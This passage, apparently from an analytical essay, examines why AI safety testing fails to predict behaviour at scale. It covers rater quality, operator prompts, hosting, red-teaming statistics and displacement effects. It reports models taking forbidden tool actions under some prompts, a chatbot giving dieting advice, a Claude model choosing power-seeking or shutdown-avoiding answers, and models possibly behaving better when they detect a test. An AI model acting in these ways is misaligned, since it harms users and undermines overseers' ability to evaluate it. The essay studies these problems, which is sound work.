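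*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets, though some of this "noise" may be real disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 American crowdworkers classified texts from published studies. The original human coders agreed with AI models about as much as with one another, but agreed less with the crowdworkers. However, each crowdworker classified only 20 texts, and classifying a text is a different task from choosing a preferred response.

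A developer could measure the effect on preference data by copying the Kenyan design. It would randomly assign comparisons from the same pool to its own trained team or to a large vendor, give both identical guidelines, and train a reward model on each set of ratings. If the model trained on the vendor's ratings predicted users' later judgements less accurately, the difference would be the accuracy lost by changing the implementer.

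### When raters use AI to answer

Several contractors on OpenAI's projects lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, according to Cox's second investigation. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a vendor that employs some of them, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Another person, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

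Nobody knows how often raters use AI to produce preference data. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers written by AI. Earlier studies they cite estimated that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers used AI for writing tasks. The rate may be lower for preference ratings, since clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing a paragraph.

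Carelessness, sabotage and AI use have different effects on the data. Suppose careful raters prefer response A to response B with probability *p*. Let a share *c* of ratings be random clicks, let a share *s* deliberately reverse the rater's real preference, and let a share *a* come from an AI model that prefers A with probability *q*. Then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = (1-c-s-a)\,p + \frac{c}{2} + s(1-p) + a\,q$$

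Liu and colleagues use a model that covers only careful choices and random clicks. The table applies the longer formula to an invented case in which 55 percent of careful raters prefer A and 20 percent of ratings are bad.

| Source of the bad ratings | Measured win rate for A |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random clicks | 54% |
| Deliberately picking the worse answer | 53% |
| An AI model that prefers A 20 percent of the time | 48% |

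Random clicks shrink A's lead from 5 points to 4, and the developer can compensate by collecting about 56 percent more ratings. Sabotage can't reverse the result unless more than half of the ratings are dishonest. AI use can reverse it at 20 percent, and more ratings wouldn't help if the new raters used AI at the same rate. Ten thousand contractors who consult the same chatbot add little more than one opinion. If the chatbot shares people's preferences, its ratings do no harm, but then the developer could have paid much less by asking the chatbot directly.

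Raters' use of AI is also hard to catch. Since people can legitimately prefer different responses, a reviewer has no correct answer to check against. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing raters with an expert therefore works poorly, and propose checking whether raters agree with themselves. That would expose random clicks, but someone who pastes every comparison into a chatbot would probably pass. Quality filters can also change the results, as a consistency filter did in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for signs such as repeated words and suspiciously fast work. They have instructions not to use AI detectors, which OpenAI's vendors consider unreliable. Asking for a written critique, as Project Lily does, at least gives reviewers something to inspect.

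Vendors' controls vary in success. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, used annotators from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, which both took steps to prevent AI use. Yet Futurism, citing leaked documents obtained by the magazine Inc, reports that a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with experts attracted large amounts of gibberish and GPT-written text in 2023 and 2024. Many of the people who submitted it were still paid.

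Better pay schemes could reduce carelessness. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. The developer loses something under either scheme because it inspects only some of a rater's work. In their model, inspecting 400 ratings instead of 100 would cut that loss by roughly three quarters under proportional pay and by a little over half under the threshold bonus.

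### Operators' instructions and tools

Many people use a language model through a product made by a company other than the model's developer. This company, called the operator, usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator may also connect the model to tools, such as a customer database.

The wording of these instructions can greatly affect a model's behaviour. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models with simulated tools and requests that would involve forbidden actions, such as retrieving private records. It repeated the requests under a neutral system prompt, one that told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one that encouraged it to use tools proactively. The share of runs in which a model attempted no forbidden action varied across the prompts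 by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 points for the most sensitive.

The study shows that an operator can make a model less safe with an innocent instruction. A business that wants complete answers might well tell its assistant to look things up before replying. The study doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would see a forbidden action, because many of those requests were deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

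Instructions can also improve a model's behaviour, though the same instruction may not work on every model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) scored 180 conversations on whether the replies helped users check the answer, from 0 (no help) to 2. A prompt asking for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever its instructions. Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. Each combination of model and prompt had only about 15 conversations, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. Still, an operator who perfected a prompt on Claude could lose the whole benefit by switching to a cheaper model.

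### Retraining and hosting

Some businesses go further and retrain a model on their own data, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. This can weaken the model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to trick into harmful answers after training on maths problems, code or short texts labelled by sentiment. These are old, small models, and newer ones may be less affected. *SPQR* (2025) found a similar pattern in image generators, which began producing harmful images again after retraining, though picture quality often stayed the same or improved. A business that checked only picture quality would have concluded that the retraining had succeeded.

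A business can also run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or pay another company to host it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes hosts that offer the same model with different speeds, safety filters and limits on how much text it can read. Some hosts also store the weights less precisely, which saves money but can change the answers.

*DiFR* (2025) sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared their output with a reference copy's. The hosts used settings meant to remove randomness, but their output differed from the reference by quite different amounts. The paper treats this as evidence of different technical setups and makes no claim about quality. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little detectable link between such differences and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. That is reassuring about accuracy,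 but neither study measured alignment. It also means that a customer can't rely on an accuracy test to detect a change by the host.

Customers may not be getting the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 services on eleven "shadow API" platforms, which resell access to models, and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the model they named. Ten of the 12 claimed to offer one of two expensive Claude models, and a reseller has a motive to substitute a cheaper model. These platforms are unlikely to be typical of established hosts, but their customers may be using a different model from the one the developer tested for safety.

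### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

A 2023 case shows how a vendor can undo the value of a careful trial. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues tested Tessa, a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders, on 700 women at high risk. It delivered a fixed programme of human-written replies. Three and six months later, the women who had used it were about 0.2 standard deviations less preoccupied with their weight and shape than a waiting-list group.

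The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to the public through Cass, the company that ran the software. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice, including a target for cutting her daily calories. The charity soon took it offline. Cass's chief executive told NPR that the company had upgraded Tessa with a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The charity said it had not known about the change.

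The trial gave good evidence about the original chatbot but almost none about the safety of the upgraded one, because the original could not compose new advice. Maxwell's report doesn't establish how often Tessa gave dieting advice, or whether the average user ended up worse off. But even occasional dieting advice is dangerous in this setting. The charity could have required Cass to get its approval and repeat the safety tests before changing how Tessa produced its answers.

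### Whether identical copies can lose anything

List's preschool would have struggled to find 30,000 teachers as good as its first 30. This problem doesn't seem to apply to a chatbot, because its developer can use exactly the same weights in every conversation.

This objection is correct about the weights, and it rules out one of the most important causes of voltage drops in social programmes. It also favours large companies that run their own products. When OpenAI serves ChatGPT itself, it controls the instructions, tools and hosting, and can test the same combination that users will get. It can then send a correction to everyone at once, whereas a school system would have to retrain its teachers one by one.

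But a model is copied only after training, so every copy repeats any mistakes the model learned from its raters. Careful raters are scarce, just as good teachers are, and that shortage affects the model during training.

The objection also leaves out everything around the weights. Vishwarupe and colleagues write a deployed system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the surrounding software, including prompts, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, such as who the users are and who supervises the system. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other first makes it ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines. The second system may avoid a dangerous recommendation that the first would make, and no test of the weights alone could tell the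 two apart.

The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how much *S* and *C* matter in practice. If a model behaved almost identically under every prompt, testing it with one prompt would be an excellent way to predict its behavior under the others. GPT-4o came close to this in Vishwarupe and colleagues' own experiment. But someone has to try several prompts to find out whether a model is this consistent, and the 57-point range in Cartagena and Teixeira's study shows how wrong it can be to assume that it is.

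The size of the problem also depends on how much of the model's use goes through other companies' products. Suppose a developer's own app handles 80 percent of conversations with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, and other companies' products handle the rest with a harm rate of 1 percent. The overall rate is 0.28 percent, nearly three times what the developer would measure in its own app, and about 70 percent of the harmful conversations happen in other companies' products.

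A developer that hosts its own model could look for such differences by testing it with its largest customers' system prompts and tools, if their contracts allow this. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how other companies have set it up, so those companies would have to run the tests themselves and repeat them whenever they changed the prompt, the tools or the host.

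## Rare failures and what red teaming can show

A failure can be too rare to affect a model's average rating and still do serious harm, for example if a chatbot helps one user in a million plan a suicide. Developers usually look for such failures through red teaming. A red team may report that a model can fail in a certain way, that it failed in a certain share of attempts, or that nobody managed to make it fail. These findings differ greatly in how well they apply to public use.

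### Showing that a failure exists

A tester who repeatedly gets a model to give dangerous instructions has shown that the model can give them. This is true however few testers there were and however strange the prompt was, so this result carries over to population scale better than any other red-team finding. It applies only to the combination of model, system prompt and filters that the tester used, since an operator's different system prompt or filters might prevent the failure or make it more likely.

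Finding a failure through red teaming is poor evidence of how often it will happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search that optimises prompts can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. Rarity is less reassuring for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If only a bizarre prompt makes a model encourage self-harm, few people in distress will ever see it do so, but one person who finds a prompt that works for misuse can publish it for thousands of others.

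Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from one safe answer that a model always answers safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

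An AI judge classified these answers, and its rare errors can add up over 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the rare failures may still be judging errors.

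### Why success rates do not carry over

Large public competitions have produced figures that look like failure rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded over 62,000 times (3.4 percent). In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 percent of their 271,588 attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 they submitted for judging.

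These percentages don't predict how often ordinary users will see a failure, because the participants were trying to cause one. They are also a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. With a selected set of attacks from the 2025 competition, one attempt per forbidden behaviour produced 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, and ten attempts per behaviour produced nearly all of them in most models.

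Testers' instructions also affect the success rate. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length and whether they defined harm. The study then used a language model as the tester, following 45 versions of real instructions in 22,500 attempts against five models. Instructions with examples of harm led to more successes, while those that defined harm led to fewer. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successes than descriptions in between. Human testers may respond differently, but a developer who rewrites the instructions between two versions of a model could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in safety.

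A failure rate can depend on whether it counts prompts or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model answered each of 328 prompts five times, and on 4 prompts (1.2 percent) it gave at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640, so their share could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. That share is the figure that matters to users, who normally see one answer at a time.

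### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

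$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback trace the rule to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

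AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6 percent, or one failure in 174 prompts. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would have nearly 6 million failures daily. A failure that occurred once in 10 million messages would still happen 100 times a day, and a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which couldn't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, could miss a failure that happened 5,000 times a day on such a service.

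The bound is too low when the trials are not independent, and many test sets contain variations on a few templates. In Kaur's example, having 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 between them reduces the effective sample size to about 29 percent of the nominal one. For 520 prompts, that would raise the upper bound to roughly 2 percent.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. If a model fails only on requests of a kind the test lacks, a clean result puts no limit on how often it will fail in use. Kaur notes that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble those of real attackers.

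### How targeted tests can help

A red team can learn much more from a small test if it concentrates on the relevant requests. The failure rate across all messages is

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{relevant request}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{relevant request})$$

Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help making a certain poison, and a model passes 300 tests with such requests. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 percent for these requests, and so 1 in 10 million for all messages. The developer would have needed to test 30 million randomly chosen messages without a failure to reach the same bound.

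This shortcut requires a good estimate of how common the requests are, and the test requests must resemble the real ones. The second condition is hard to meet. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. The 300 requests would therefore have to cover the many ways people phrase the same question. Targeted tests also can't put an upper bound on the rate of a failure that nobody thought to test for.

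### The evidential ceiling

A developer may also want to know how much a clean result should change its confidence in a model. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget.

Suppose a model is either risky, with a harm rate of *p*, or safer, with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that a risky model would pass divided by the chance that a safer one would:

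$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. The table starts from even odds and applies Kaur's formulas to a test with 520 prompts.

| Harm rate if risky | Harm rate if safer | Chance it is risky after no failures | Chance it is risky after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 43.5% | 60.7% |
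| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% | 66.6% |

A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so a test with no failures cuts the odds that the model is risky to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the harm rate were 1 in 100,000, a risky model and a safer one would both almost certainly pass, so the result would hardly change the odds.

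At the 1 percent level, finding just one failure makes the safer model more likely, because the riskier one would usually have failed several times. For rarer harms, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, but it can at most double the odds that the model is the riskier one, because the two harm rates differ only by a factor of two.

A larger test helps, but the rarer the harm, the larger the test must be. To halve the odds that a model is risky, a developer needs 138 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and about 139,000 at 1 in 100,000. The eight test sets that Kaur examined contain at most 2,100 items. The standard should also be higher when mistakes would do more harm. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want the odds cut to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in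 100 and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 work. Kaur's contribution is to show, before a test is run, which claims it could support. Comparing each harm rate with half that rate is one choice among many, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 520 prompts 99.5 percent of the time, so passing would hardly distinguish it even from a model that never failed.

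### Why a high success rate is not enough

Skilled red teamers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptably safe model. If *n* independent campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign finds a failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If a developer instead tested a list of prompts, and unsafe models caused harm in 1 in 1,000 trials and safe ones in 1 in 2,000, it would need about 4,400 trials without harm to get the same reduction.

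Now suppose the campaign finds a failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, perhaps because the judges count trivial lapses as failures. A clean result would then be no evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe models would be equally likely to produce one. If the campaign instead finds a failure in 85 percent of safe models, five clean campaigns reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of about 7.6, still less than one campaign of the more discriminating kind.

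A developer can estimate *q*₁ by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but rarely report how often their testers catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because the developer needs a model that it already has good reason to consider safe. Both estimates could mislead if the new model behaves better when it recognises a test.

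Developers must also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign. A second campaign requires a new tester or a fresh start, and the developer must not share what the earlier tester learned.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

Two requests may both get a refusal even though the model would comply with one of them once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues use such differences to forecast failures before they happen. Their method has four steps:

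1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 queries. For each one, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
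4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which case the probability for the riskiest of *n* queries satisfies

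$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with *C* and *k* set by the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the logarithm by the same proportion. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the probability will be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

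Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of forecasts for the riskiest query, 72 percent were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk much more often.

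Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. That takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for key terms. The method predicted 75 percent of the cases in which no test query had an even chance of eliciting the information but a later query did.

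The method also worked for behaviour that didn't involve an attacker. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model would do when it can take the action.

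Better ways to estimate elicitation probabilities could make these forecasts more useful. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight the samples by how likely the original model is to give the same answers. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but devotes more computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

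Jones and colleagues assume in all their forecasts that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they suggest using past conversations or a small public trial as the test set. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary use of similar models, since changes in what people asked caused only modest errors in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. It is much less reasonable for attackers, who adapt to each model, or for users who give a more capable model new kinds of work. The size of the extrapolation also matters. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion messages requires a factor of a million.

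### Red teamers as a small pool

Testers are more likely to notice failures in languages they speak and subjects they know. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is in English, and most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law and ethics. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) cite criticisms that in-house teams lack diversity and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might choose.

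Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, describes testers who work with conflicting definitions of harm and little guidance. Recruiting experts doesn't necessarily solve this. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum acceptable score.

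The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed out of principle more than carelessness. One put safety first, one wanted to keep the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Three raters are too few to establish how common each view is among psychiatrists, but the study shows that a developer who hires one psychiatrist to judge a red team's findings could get a very different harm rate by hiring another.

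Raters may agree much more when the task is more structured. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a detailed scoring guide for suicide risk and reached a reliability of about 0.77. The two studies used different conversations and scales, so the scoring guide may not explain the whole difference. Clinicians who agree on how to apply a guide might still disagree about whether it covers the right things.

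Public exercises have made the pool of testers larger and more varied. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight models and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a pilot open to any adult living in the country, with 457 participants. Kennedy and colleagues report that the participants tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful food advice.

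A different pool of testers can find failures that developers who test mainly in English for deliberate misuse could easily overlook. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, published by the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a late 2024 exercise in which 54 experts in language, society and culture from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias. Over 300 more people took part online. The experts, who were told to write as ordinary users, collected 1,335 biased outputs in half a day, 86 percent of which took only one prompt. In one case, a model gave a biased answer when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

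Prompts in regional languages produced 69 percent of the biased outputs. This suggests that safety training works less well in those languages, but the summary doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, and the testers' fluency affected the results. IMDA treats the findings as indicative only.

Red teaming exercises are better at finding new kinds of failure than at ruling them out. If the DEF CON conversations had been spread evenly, each combination of model and topic would have had only about 100. Even if none of those 100 had shown harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would still have been about 3 percent.

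### Small percentages of 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations and 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure corresponds to about 560,000 people (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*) and the second to 1.2 million.

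These estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis indicate how many people could be affected by a failure that occurs only in such conversations. They don't measure how often the model fails or show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. A random sample of 1,000 weekly users would probably include no one with signs of psychosis or mania and only one or two with signs of suicidal planning.

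The estimates are also uncertain because errors matter more when a condition is rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.03 percent of users, about 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who describe their plans indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error and says its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

Judging the model's responses adds more uncertainty. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review over 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each called half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time. The clinicians still found fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, including 52 percent fewer in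 conversations about self-harm and suicide.

In a separate test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91 percent of the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards, according to its automatic grader. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. The other 9 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people got a bad response each week.

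OpenAI estimates that the rate of responses falling short of its standards in real conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 65 percent, but it doesn't give the rate itself. If the share of the 1.2 million people who received such a response fell from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, about 4,200 people a week would still receive one. If it fell from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, about 42,000 would.

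## Effects that appear only when everyone uses the system

A general-equilibrium effect (*G* in the five-part sum) is a change in prices, behaviour or competition that appears only when many people are treated at once. A developer could test a model on representative users, in ordinary conditions and inside the finished product, and still miss this effect, because an ordinary trial treats a few people and leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

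Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, and coaching doubles a person's odds of getting one compared with someone who has no coach.

| Share coached | Coached people who get a job | Uncoached people who get a job | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.5% | 49.8% | 16.7 points | 50% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.2 points | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | – | – | 50% |

A trial comparing coached with uncoached people would show a benefit of about 17 percentage points at either share of people coached. But coaching creates no jobs here, so nobody gains once everyone has a coach. The losses are hard to detect in the small trial because each uncoached person's chance of getting a job falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

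Let *T*(*s*) and *U*(*s*) be the success rates of treated and untreated people when a share *s* of the population is treated. An ordinary trial measures *T*(*s*) − *U*(*s*). The effect on the whole population is

$$sT(s) + (1-s)U(s) - U(0) = s\,[T(s)-U(s)] - [U(0)-U(s)]$$

The last term is displacement, the loss to people who were not treated. To measure it, researchers need *U*(0), the success rate in places where nobody gets the treatment.

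### The French job-placement trial

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) measured displacement in a French scheme for young graduates who had gone at least six months without stable work. The government paid private agencies up to €2,100 for each person they placed in a lasting job. According to a 2012 presentation of the trial, a caseworker in the scheme handled 30 job seekers instead of the usual 120.

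The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer counselling to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers, whom they chose by lottery. This gave them two kinds of untreated people: those who competed with counselled rivals, and those in areas where nobody was offered counselling.

J-PAL's summary *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that, after eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than untreated people in the same areas. But those untreated people were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas with no counselling. People offered counselling were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than if the scheme had not existed, a difference too small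 to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial, which compares treated and untreated people in the same areas, would have shown only the 2.5-point difference and made the scheme look successful.

Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, people who were not offered counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the scheme. Only 35 percent of those offered counselling took it up, so many of the others in that group also lost jobs to people who had been counselled. After 12 months the original gain had disappeared.

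These figures give only an uncertain estimate of the displacement. If half the job seekers in an area receive the offer, the formula gives 0.5 × 2.5 − 2.1, or a loss of 0.85 points for the area as a whole. Counselling is unlikely to have destroyed jobs, and the standard errors in the 2012 presentation were about one point each, so the loss could easily be due to chance. In that presentation, which used results after six months, Crépon and colleagues found displacement among men but not among women, and estimated that the scheme had created about twice as many jobs as it had displaced. In the published article, however, they found very little net benefit. In both versions, comparing neighbours overstated the benefit, at least for men.

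Testing five different shares is more informative than comparing 0 with 100 percent. If displacement grows steadily with the share treated, a government can predict the effect of a modest expansion, but if displacement appears suddenly at 75 percent, a trial at 25 percent would be falsely reassuring.

### Job applications written by AI

A job seeker who asks a chatbot for a better cover letter usually gets one. But employers read cover letters partly because a good one takes effort, and someone who puts effort into an application may also put effort into the job. If anyone can produce a good letter in seconds, employers can no longer learn much from it.

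Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the details of the job. Before ChatGPT's release, raising that score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Higher-scoring applications had also taken more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

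After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and a high score no longer predicted successful completion. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less effort. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, while the share of jobs that led to a hire barely changed, so an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Other changes on the website may have contributed, but one would expect this pattern when applying takes less effort and the number of jobs stays the same.

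These results were measured, but the paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to model a market where written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, which roughly offset employers' losses from hiring less able workers.

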